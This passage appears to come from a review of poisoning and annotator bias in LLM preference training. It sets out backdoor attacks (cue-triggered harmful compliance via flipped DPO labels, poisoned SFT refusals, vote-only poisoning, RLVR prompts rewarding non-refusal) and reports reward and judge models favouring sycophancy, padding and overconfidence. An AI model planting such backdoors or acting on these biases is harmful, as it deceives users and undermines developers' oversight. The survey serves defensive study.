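The annotator in that simulation could only choose between answers that a model had written. Best-of-Venom (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also gives the attacker control over the answers, which is closer to a dataset publisher's position. Adding invented comparisons equal to 1–5% of the original dataset was enough to make the trained model mention a chosen subject in a favourable or unfavourable tone. RankPoison, an attack first published in 2023, returns to flipping labels, with the aim of making answers longer so that they take more computation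 to produce, either in general or only when a cue is present.

In *PoisonBench*, the broadest comparison of models, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights on poisoned feedback. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of Anthropic's human comparisons by using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the preferred answers so that they mentioned a particular company or political subject. In the other, they poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback's GPT-4 judgements by swapping the preferred and rejected answers with respect to one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

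In the first attack, the cue increased the share of answers that mentioned the target by between less than 1 and 82 percentage points, averaged over four targets, depending on the model. Model size doesn't explain the spread. The 14B and 32B Qwen-2.5 models were easier to poison than the 0.5B model, with increases of 78 and 54 points compared with 8, but in Llama-2 the increase was 67 points at 7B and only 12 at 13B. These figures also don't reliably rank the models, because on Llama-3-8B changing only the cue moved the result for one target from 5 points to 97.

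The second attack reduced helpfulness by 21 to 58 points, as scored by a separate reward model, but honesty by at most 12. The swapped answers may have differed less in honesty than in helpfulness, in which case training on them would reduce honesty less even if honesty were no better protected.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate in the first attack between 0.01% and 5%. For Llama-3-8B and one company name, they fitted the line

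$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $r$ is the poisoning rate and $f$ is the share of answers that mention the company. According to this formula, the company appears in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.07% at a rate of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 78% at 5%. The researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect. For this model and target, though, their own formula suggests that very little happens below 1% and that the effect then climbs steeply. (It can't climb for long, since $f$ can't exceed 100%.)

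In the same experiments, when the cues in the poisoned data belonged to an ordered series, later members of the series also set off the backdoor, although the models had never seen them in training. A developer who finds and blocks one cue may therefore leave others that work. Switching to a different preference-training formula reduced the damage only a little. On Llama-2-7B the average damage was 30 points with DPO, 28.6 with the version of DPO that corrects for random label flips, and 22.7 with IPO, the most resistant of the four alternatives. In theory, the correction should help little here, because these flips all point the same way.

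### DPO and RLHF under the same attack

None of those alternatives uses a separate reward model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared DPO directly with RLHF on Llama-3-8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. Their attacker can corrupt the SFT examples, the preference data, or both. For the preference data, they used the same human comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, again adding a cue and flipping the label. They then counted how often the models complied with harmful requests containing the cue.

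Poisoning SFT was easy. The SFT data contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Corrupting 2% of those refusals, or about 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of requests that contained the cue. But further training on clean preference data, with either DPO or RLHF, almost eliminated the effect.

Poisoning only the preference data worked far better against DPO than against RLHF. With DPO, flipping 1.5% of the comparisons produced 92.8% compliance and flipping 2% produced 100%. With RLHF, even flipping 5% had almost no effect on its own. The RLHF attack succeeded only when the researchers also poisoned the SFT examples, and even then it failed on the 1.7B model and worked only on larger ones. This fits the explanation above for why the second stage is hard to poison. Poisoned SFT examples teach the chatbot to write harmful answers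 when it sees the cue, which gives the corrupted reward model such answers to reinforce.

The newer result also casts some doubt on the 5% figure from 2023. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned examples in their SFT data, so their attack may also have relied on poisoning both stages. They state that it works with clean SFT data, which is hard to reconcile with the newer result. Sanderson and colleagues don't settle this, however, because they label their results for poisoned comparisons alone as coming from the 1.7B model, which resisted the attack anyway.

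Sanderson and colleagues call this pattern the "single-attacker illusion": an attack on one stage looks harmless until someone combines it with an attack on another. The description fits RLHF but overstates the case for DPO, where poisoning one dataset was enough to produce 92.8% compliance. Corrupting DPO did take fewer records when attacks were combined. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons produced 100% compliance. If the researchers used the whole harmlessness dataset, that is roughly 450 corrupted records, against about 640 for the attack that reached 92.8%. How the poison is split between the two datasets matters, though, since 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the comparisons produced only 60.8% compliance.

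The order of the training stages also affects whether a backdoor survives. In a process of SFT, then DPO, then RLHF, a clean DPO stage after poisoned SFT suppressed the backdoor enough that a corrupted reward model could not restore it. Poison introduced during DPO persisted through RLHF. When two attackers poisoned different stages using different cues, the later attacker's cue had the larger effect.

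Other studies have also found RLHF harder to poison. Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier work by Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025), who found DPO more vulnerable. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared RLHF with SFT and with training on automatically checkable tasks, and found RLHF the hardest of the three to poison. DPO is probably easier to poison because it trains directly on the answers in the dataset, so the model doesn't have to produce the harmful answer first. Nika and colleagues' theory predicted that DPO would be more robust for distant targets, but it relied on assumptions that ordinary DPO doesn't meet, and these experiments mostly found the opposite.

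Even with DPO, a model can learn to prefer a bad answer without learning to give it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) mainly study publishers whose training data raises a model's test scores while planting a backdoor. With SFT on data that was 2–10% poisoned, their backdoors worked on 82–100% of new prompts. They then tried DPO on two models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's human comparisons with 10% poisoned pairs mixed in. In those pairs the preferred answer volunteered a negative opinion about a certain topic, and the rejected answer gave similar information without the opinion.

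| Model | Poisoned training pairs ordered as the attacker wanted, before and after DPO | New prompts on the topic that drew the negative opinion, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Wu and colleagues point out that DPO rewards a model for the gap in probability between two answers, not for making the preferred one likely. Suppose the preferred answer starts with a probability of one in a billion and the rejected answer with ten in a billion. Training can reverse their order by making the rejected answer a hundred times less likely, but the model will still almost never write the preferred one.

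This may well be the reason, but the first column covers pairs from the training data and the second covers new prompts, so the models may instead have memorised the pairs without learning a general rule. Testing the ordering on new pairs would have separated the two explanations. The researchers also trained each model only once. Still, the result differs sharply from Sanderson and colleagues' 100% at a much lower poisoning rate. The two studies targeted different behaviours, and it may be easier to restore compliance that safety training had suppressed than to teach a model to volunteer an opinion.

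### What an ordinary user's votes can do

All these attackers can alter records in a dataset, but the user in the coin-flip attack by Hillel and colleagues can only write prompts and vote on the replies. Given a coin-flip prompt, GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 47%, so the attacker gets many false answers to upvote.

The researchers mainly trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and checked their results on Qwen2.5-7B. Most of their experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes because it learns from single answers marked good or bad. A typical training set had 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from UltraFeedback, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for honest users' votes.

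The first experiment tested an attacker who can put false answers straight into the training data, to find out how much KTO could change the model in the best case for the attacker. After this training, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures are an upper bound for a less powerful attacker, the user who can only prompt and vote, who did less well.

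| What the attacker wanted | Training method | False or insecure option chosen, before | False or insecure option chosen, after | Open-ended answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | KTO | 5% | 51–65% | Almost none |
| Belief in false financial news | KTO | 34% | 81% | Almost none |
| Insecure program code | KTO | Not given | 53% | 60% |
| Belief in an invented animal | DPO | Not given | 11% | 5% |

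The multiple-choice questions included the false statement, so the model only had to pick it. When the researchers asked an open question instead, the models trained on invented animals or false news went back to their usual answers. This held for training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, of which 10% to 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, 16% of the open-ended answers contained the falsehood, but half of the examples were poisoned, and no single user of a large service could expect to supply that share of the feedback.

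Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the program both securely and insecurely, so votes only had to make the insecure version more likely, whereas teaching it a new fact requires overriding what it has already learned. If so, the realistic danger is that votes make existing bad behavior more common.

The researchers describe the DPO results as comparable to those with KTO, which overstates the similarity. Their wording leaves it unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either would be far below 51–65%.

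The model's general ability hardly changed. On a shortened test of general knowledge, it scored 63.2% before false answers were inserted directly and 62.9% afterwards, and it stayed at about 60% after the attack by votes. However, such a short test could miss small losses.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a commercial chatbot. The researchers trained only small models and used GPT-5 just to check the prompt. Software, rather than real people, cast the votes according to a fixed rule, and every vote went into training with full weight. A company might discard repetitive prompts, limit how much one account can contribute, or not train on individual votes at all, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not test such safeguards. The attacker's 10% share is also very high for one person. However, casting 200 votes takes only a few hours, and that number happens to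 match OpenAI's limit on prompts from one user ID for InstructGPT. The study shows that votes alone can plant a falsehood or a bad habit in a model. Its abstract also claims that a single user can cause lasting changes for everyone, which is true of the simulated service but untested on any real one.

### Whether the share or the number matters

The danger from a lone user depends largely on whether an attacker needs a certain share of the feedback or a certain number of records. If the attacker needs five per cent, that is about 2,000 of HelpSteer3's 40,476 comparisons, but 50,000 in a dataset of a million, which is more than any one annotator could produce. If a few hundred records are enough regardless of the total, collecting more feedback gives no protection.

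Rando and Tramèr suspect that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number. When they trained the chatbot on the prompts twice at a poisoning rate of 3%, training included about 2,550 poisoned prompts, yet the backdoor was weaker than after a single pass at 5%, which included 2,130. But half of the 2,550 were repeats, which may teach a model less than new examples would. Rando and Tramèr also kept the size of the dataset fixed throughout, so the share and the number always rose together.

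Hillel and colleagues did vary the two separately, using the false financial news, and came to the opposite conclusion. In another multiple-choice test, a model trained on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still chose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. For pre-training, both they and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cite Souly and colleagues, who found that about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of the amount of clean text.

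These results are compatible because diluting poisoned records with clean ones protects a model only if the clean records counteract the poisoned ones. In the DPO formula, the effect of one flipped label on the average gradient shrinks as the dataset grows, which suggests that the share of poisoned records should determine the damage. But a developer who goes through a larger dataset once also takes more training steps, so the total effect of the same poisoned records stays about the same unless the added clean records counteract it. Clean feedback about recipes does not correct a false claim about the stock market, and Hillel and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. In Rando and Tramèr's data, by contrast, the clean comparisons taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour the attacker wanted to undo.

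Clarke and colleagues showed that clean data can even help the attacker in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In one experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that all contained a certain name. The lists contained no German, but a copy of a model can pick up such habits from data that seem unrelated. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written without the German instruction for prompts that didn't contain the name. With both sets of lists, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra steps were not the cause.

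Their explanation is that in the poisoned data the name and the number task always occur together, so training has no reason to connect the German habit with the name. Clean lists show the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the only remaining explanation. They summarise this in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the habit that the cue brings out is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

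Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the cue, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$), 5,000 poisoned examples on their own give $L$ = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 76%. With only 100 poisoned examples, the same clean data gives 6%. In this model, the number of poisoned examples limits how high $L$ can go, and closely matched clean examples bring $L$ closer to that limit.

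In these experiments, poisoned examples generally had more effect when mixed with clean ones. Among 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the habit. General instruction data in place of the clean lists had no such effect. With 30,000 lists in total, the habit was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all were. The effect was not limited to harmless quirks. In another experiment, the researchers trained on examples of a model cheating on small tasks, each with a system prompt asking it to cheat. Under that prompt, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7% with the cheating examples alone to 15.7% when four-fifths of the data was clean.

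The formula can't explain why 50,000 poisoned examples were enough for Gemma-3-4B without any clean data. At very low poisoning rates, adding still more clean data also weakened the backdoor again. Clarke and colleagues didn't test preference data, but there are still grounds for concern, because poisoned comparisons usually sit among clean comparisons of the same kind that lack the cue, and that arrangement strengthened the backdoor in SFT. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by adding increasing numbers of closely matched clean comparisons to a fixed set of poisoned ones and measuring the trained model's behaviour. Until somebody does, a low poisoning rate is weak evidence that a feedback dataset is safe.

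### Whether checkable rewards remove the risk

A developer could try to avoid false judgements by relying on tasks where a program checks the answer. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether this removes the danger.

Sanderson and colleagues leave such training out of their experiments. In an appendix they describe GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that developers often use with checkable tasks, as essentially robust to preference poisoning, because no outside judgements enter the process. (The protection comes from the checkable reward. GRPO itself also works with a reward model, and then it inherits that model's faults.)

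Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor in this kind of training without touching the program that checks the answers. Their attacker adds training prompts on which a model that refuses a harmful request also loses the reward for solving a problem. They added about 200 such prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or programming, and trained models with between 3 and 14 billion weights. Before training, Llama-3-8B complied with 9% of harmful requests that contained the backdoor's cue. It complied with 11% after training on clean mathematics problems and 76% after training on the poisoned set. Its accuracy on mathematics was about 38% in both cases. The attack worked about equally well whatever the amount of clean data, as long as the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same.

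Some of that effect comes from the cue itself, which is a long instruction rather than a single word. On one set of harmful requests, adding the cue raised the compliance of an untouched Qwen2.5-7B from 2% to 18%, and poisoned training raised it to 59%. Guo and colleagues admit that a cue of this length is easier to detect.

The two papers are about different attackers. Sanderson and colleagues are right that nobody can corrupt judgements that the developer never collects. But the attacker in Guo and colleagues' paper supplies prompts that lead a correctly working checking program to reward the wrong behaviour. A developer who switches to checkable rewards therefore still has to know where the prompts came from.

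## What feedback datasets show about annotators' biases

In a poisoning experiment, researchers know what is wrong with the data because they put the fault there themselves. An ordinary feedback dataset has no record of its annotators' biases, so researchers have to infer from the annotators' choices what they were rewarding.

### How to measure a bias in existing labels

The simplest way to look for bias in a feedback dataset is to count how often answers with a given feature are preferred. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, a public dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. This doesn't show that the formatting caused the preference, because answers with lists may also be longer or more complete, or a better model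 may have written them.

A regression removes some of these rival explanations:

$$P(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $y=1$ means that the annotator chose answer A, $z$ is how much more of the feature A has than B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. The constant $\alpha$ and the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the labels. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty in RLHF.) If lists win only because they make answers longer, the length term will account for the wins and $\beta$ will be close to zero. But the regression can adjust only for measured properties. If answers with lists also tend to be more accurate, and accuracy isn't in the formula, $\beta$ will partly reflect annotators' preference for accuracy.

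The result is therefore a correlation, but it still matters because a reward model trained on the same labels can learn it, whatever the annotators' real reasons were.

Rewriting the answers comes closer to showing cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it with more of one feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so both versions had the small unintended wording changes that any rewrite introduces. If people still choose one version more often, the feature is the likely reason.

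Some pairs, though, differ in more than the intended feature. In one published example, on the benefits of exercise, only the length should differ, but the longer version also uses technical terms such as "cortisol". In another, one version should only be vaguer, but it also organises its content under a series of list-like labels. A reward model that favoured structured answers would then appear to favour vague ones.

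### Finding features that nobody has named

Both methods test only the features a researcher has thought of. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses software to generate the features instead.

An embedding model first turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting B's list from A's gives a record of how the two answers differ, though a person can't read it.

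They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It learns 32 features and reconstructs each difference from about four of them on average, because two answers usually differ in just a few respects. A feature's value is positive if A has more of it and negative if B does. Each dataset gets its own 32 features. The researchers also tried using more features, but the extra ones were mostly redundant and didn't improve predictions of the annotators' choices.

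GPT-5 reads five pairs with extreme values for a feature and suggests a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". GPT-5-mini then applies the description to 300 other pairs. If its judgments don't match the feature's values better than chance, the researchers discard the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain. The researchers then run the regression above on each of these, holding length constant.

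The answers in a feedback dataset limit which of its annotators' preferences it can measure. If none of the answers flatter the user, for example, the dataset cannot show whether annotators like flattery. PRISM and Community Alignment are two collections in which people discuss values with chatbots. Their annotators received the same instruction, but the datasets recorded different preferences. PRISM's answers come from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers come from one model that was prompted to give four answers with diverse values, so they differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

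The features seem to capture real reasons for annotators' choices. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. When predicting choices on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena), the features achieve 93% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, but on HH-RLHF they achieve only 30%. A bias missing from the HH-RLHF list may therefore still be in the data.

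### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to these four datasets and three others: Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the Tulu 3 mixture, whose labels come mostly from GPT-4o instead of people. They left out questions with an objectively correct answer, so the results concern style, tone and safety more than accuracy.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Approximate win rate against an answer with less of the feature |
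|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 35% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 60% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 | 46% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 26% |
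| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 33% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 55% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 33% |
| Tulu 3 | Gives a short, minimal answer | −34 | 33% |

The change in win rate is how often an answer wins when it has more of the feature than the other answer, minus how often it wins when it has less. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers, so a change of −31 points means that the refusing answer wins about 35% of the time and the other answer about 65%. The last column gives this conversion for each row.

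LMArena's visitors vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators vote against answers that go along with violent or illegal requests. This difference could come from the groups' tasks rather than their morals. Anthropic's annotators judged part of HH-RLHF specifically for harmlessness, whereas LMArena's visitors pick the answer they like better, often to a request they wrote themselves.

To compare datasets more directly, the researchers had GPT-5-mini look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. A critical tone that emphasised harms made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely on Community Alignment. Developers often combine several feedback datasets, and when the labels conflict, the preferences may cancel out or affect the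 model in unexpected ways.

Community Alignment's annotators tended to reject answers that mentioned sustainability, probably because those answers strayed from the question. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, an answer lectured them on renting clothes to protect the planet. Another user wanted help building a first website and was told about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about three-quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Their choices were sensible, but a reward model trained on them might generalise wrongly and mark down sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it.

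Annotators for HH-RLHF disliked answers that expressed uncertainty, perhaps because many of those answers were unhelpful. A model could learn from this to sound certain when it shouldn't, and Movva and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training on HH-RLHF does increase overconfidence.

The plain-language descriptions are also less precise than they look. The refusal feature is active in 16% of LMArena pairs, but a separate check by a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. Answers described as avoiding sexual content lose 14 points, but answers described as producing erotic content instead of refusing gain only 1 point, so the first result may not mean that voters want such content. The researchers recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading the underlying examples.

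### Relabelling the votes against refusals

For the refusal feature, Movva and colleagues changed the labels as well as measuring correlations. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the result. They tested the model on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

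The reward model trained on the original votes was right only 8.9% of the time, so it systematically scored unsafe answers higher than safe ones. After 1,000 swaps, it was right 46.2% of the time. Its scores on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. The two LMArena releases held about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small group of votes had a large effect.

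This is much stronger evidence than a regression coefficient, because the researchers changed the labels and saw the behaviour change. But it doesn't fully establish that the original votes caused the poor score. Swapping a label removes a vote against refusing and also adds a vote in favour, and adding 1,000 votes for refusals might improve a reward model's safety score even if something else had lowered it. Deleting the same pairs would have separated the two effects. The researchers also tested only the reward model and didn't train a chatbot with it.

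Swapping the thousand most extreme votes treats them all as mistakes, though some may not have been. In one of the four published examples, a user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints, with a burp, that she has eaten the other passengers. One model wrote the interview and the other declined because of "implied harmful acts". Many readers would call the story harmless black comedy and the refusal the worse answer. Other examples are plainly sexual or worse, and many developers would want a refusal there.

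The choice also matters outside training because the same votes determine LMArena's public ranking of models. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the swapped labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 112.

### Biases that models show more strongly than people

Bharadwaj and colleagues used their rewritten pairs to compare human judgments with those of models used in place of human annotators. They tested five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair. Paid workers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. They gave the same pairs to four open reward models trained on the Skywork collection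 and to three commercial models acting as judges.

On average, the reward models chose the version with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4%. They chose padded answers 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose answers with more jargon less than half the time (47.5%), but still more than twice as often as people did (20.9%). The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

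The researchers also calculated how strongly a difference in each feature correlated with a response being preferred. The correlation across the five features averaged −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the reward models', so people slightly disfavored features that the reward models tended to score higher. An investigator who finds that a chatbot pads its answers therefore can't conclude that annotators rewarded padding. The reward model may have magnified a slight preference or acquired one that the annotators didn't have, and reinforcement learning can then amplify it further.

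Some magnification occurs because the test counts which answer scores higher, regardless of the margin. Suppose a reward model learns exactly the preference in the Skywork labels, where lists win 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it will score lists about 0.64 points higher. If two answers differ in nothing else, the list will score higher in every pair, giving lists a 100% win rate. In ordinary data, other differences often outweigh such a small lead, but the rewriting procedure is designed to remove them.

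Bias in the training labels can't fully explain the reward models' preferences. The models also preferred padded and vague answers, although the labels' correlations with length and vagueness were close to those in people's judgements of the rewritten pairs. These preferences may come from pre-training, or from properties that accompany good answers and that the researchers' simple measures missed.

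It is also unclear how well the training labels reflect annotators' biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues call them human preferences, but the Skywork collection combines human judgements, such as those in HelpSteer2, with comparisons built using language models, such as those in OffsetBias. If language models made some of the choices that favoured lists, the 65.5% doesn't measure human bias alone.

The human judgments in the comparison are also noisy. The paper reports 71.9% agreement among the people who judged length, but it counts a two-to-one vote as 67% agreement, so all three people agreed on only about 16% of the pairs. Three people voting at random would all agree 25% of the time. The same calculation gives 22% for sycophancy and 57% for vagueness, where people had much clearer views. Even a perfect reward model would often conflict with such uncertain majorities, so some of the 39.4%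 disagreement must come from this noise.

Together, the two papers suggest that people like long answers mostly for their content. Movva and colleagues found that very brief answers lost badly in PKU-SafeRLHF and in GPT-4o's judgements for Tulu 3, even with word count held constant. When GPT-4o lengthened an answer without being asked to add anything useful, people usually didn't prefer the longer version. However, their preference for lists and headings appears in both kinds of evidence.

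On sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, which fits the earlier finding in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that people have no general preference for agreement. The reward models chose it at a similar rate, but the commercial models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human annotators with a model to avoid human vanity could end up with feedback that favors sycophancy more.

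### A repair using rewritten answers

If a reward model has learned to associate jargon with quality, a developer can add comparisons in which the answer with jargon is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and left the preferred answer unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs for each feature, in some cases with extra examples from Chatbot Arena.

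The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the inflated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
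|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Disagreement seems to have grown for structure and sycophancy, but the intervals are too wide to be sure. Before the correction, the reward models favored structure about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less, so there was no excess to remove. The losing answer has the feature in every added pair, so the reward model learns to penalize the feature rather than give it no weight. Developers should therefore measure what people want before correcting a supposed bias.

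A reward model repaired for vagueness, jargon and length together chose padded answers 45.2% of the time, still more often than people did. It chose answers with jargon just over 23% of the time, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Its score on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with any of the repaired reward models, so we don't know how much of the improvement users would notice.

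### Bias or a difference in values

So far "people" has meant an average. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate effect for each person. They assume that these effects follow a bell curve around the average:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

Here $\beta_{j,a}$ is the effect of feature $j$ on annotator $a$, $\beta_j$ is the average effect, and $\tau_j$ is the spread of effects across annotators. For prose instead of lists, the average is −0.37 and the spread is 0.42, the largest of any feature. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators still prefer prose. For sustainability, the average is −0.28 and the spread is 0.22, so by the same reasoning about one annotator in ten favours it.

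Some of these differences follow social groups. Attitudes to sustainability varied with politics and country, while attitudes to answers that offered cultural or spiritual reflections varied with politics and education. Annotators from different countries also differed in how they judged advice that favoured traditional choices and respect for authority. Preferences for prose over lists varied with age, gender and education. Movva and colleagues report the statistical significance of these differences but not their size, and in a big dataset even a tiny difference can be significant. The results show that changing who annotates could change the labels, but not by how much.

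The 18% who prefer prose aren't making a mistake, and they wouldn't change their minds if somebody pointed out their preference. Training on a single pooled preference ignores them, and a developer who treated their votes as label noise would discard accurate information about what they want. A shared bias is different because the annotators would probably disown it if somebody pointed it out. For example, people who choose a longer answer because it seems thorough would presumably change their minds if they discovered that it only repeats itself.

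By this standard, many of LMArena's votes against refusals express a real preference, because the voters wanted the story and chose the answer that provided it. A developer can still decide, for reasons the voters didn't consider, that its model should refuse. In that case, the mistake is to treat those votes as judgements about safety.

Movva and colleagues suggest letting users adjust low-risk features such as formatting, but not political ones. Adjusting only the preference for prose or lists, using 16 conversations per annotator, slightly improved predictions of that person's other choices, by up to 1.1%.

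### Instructions, pay and time

Annotators also respond to what their employer asks for. Lambert describes instructions for preference data as intricate documents, full of priorities and corner cases, that the buyer and the vendor agree on in advance. A typical contract might run six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches while both sides work out what they want. Instructions may target a known bias directly. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI contractors who rate real ChatGPT conversations check whether the answers are too sycophantic. Their votes against flattery would then partly reflect the instructions, so they wouldn't show what the same people would choose for themselves.

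Good instructions help less if annotators have no time to apply them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Of those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they were inadequately trained for. A union that campaigns for these workers has an interest in such findings, and 160 people can't represent the whole industry. But a former rater of Google's Bard chatbot gave a similar account in 2023, telling The Register that raters could get two minutes for something that would really take 15, according to Fortune (2023).

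Pay can also differ between people doing similar work. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, the contractor GlobalLogic first paid skilled raters of Google's AI products $28–32 an hour, then hired new ones through other firms at $18–22. An organiser quoted by The Nation (2025) estimates that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Differences in training and deadlines among so many employers could easily produce differences between batches, like those in HelpSteer3.

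Hurried annotators probably rely more on what they can see at a glance, such as length and headings, but none of these accounts tests this, because none compares the labels of rushed and unrushed workers. Low pay isn't a sufficient explanation either. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid their annotators the equivalent of $15 an hour, and those annotators still mostly rejected padding and jargon.

### Pasted answers, spam and sabotage

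A tired annotator can also hand the work to a chatbot. Fortune reported in 2023 that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform were already doing so, and the practice has continued despite attempts to ban it. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they said was a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it catches.

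Annotators who use AI to produce their feedback are difficult to catch. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead. Signs include repetitive wording and suspiciously fast completion. These are easier to see in written feedback than in a choice between two answers, where a copied judgement looks like any other.

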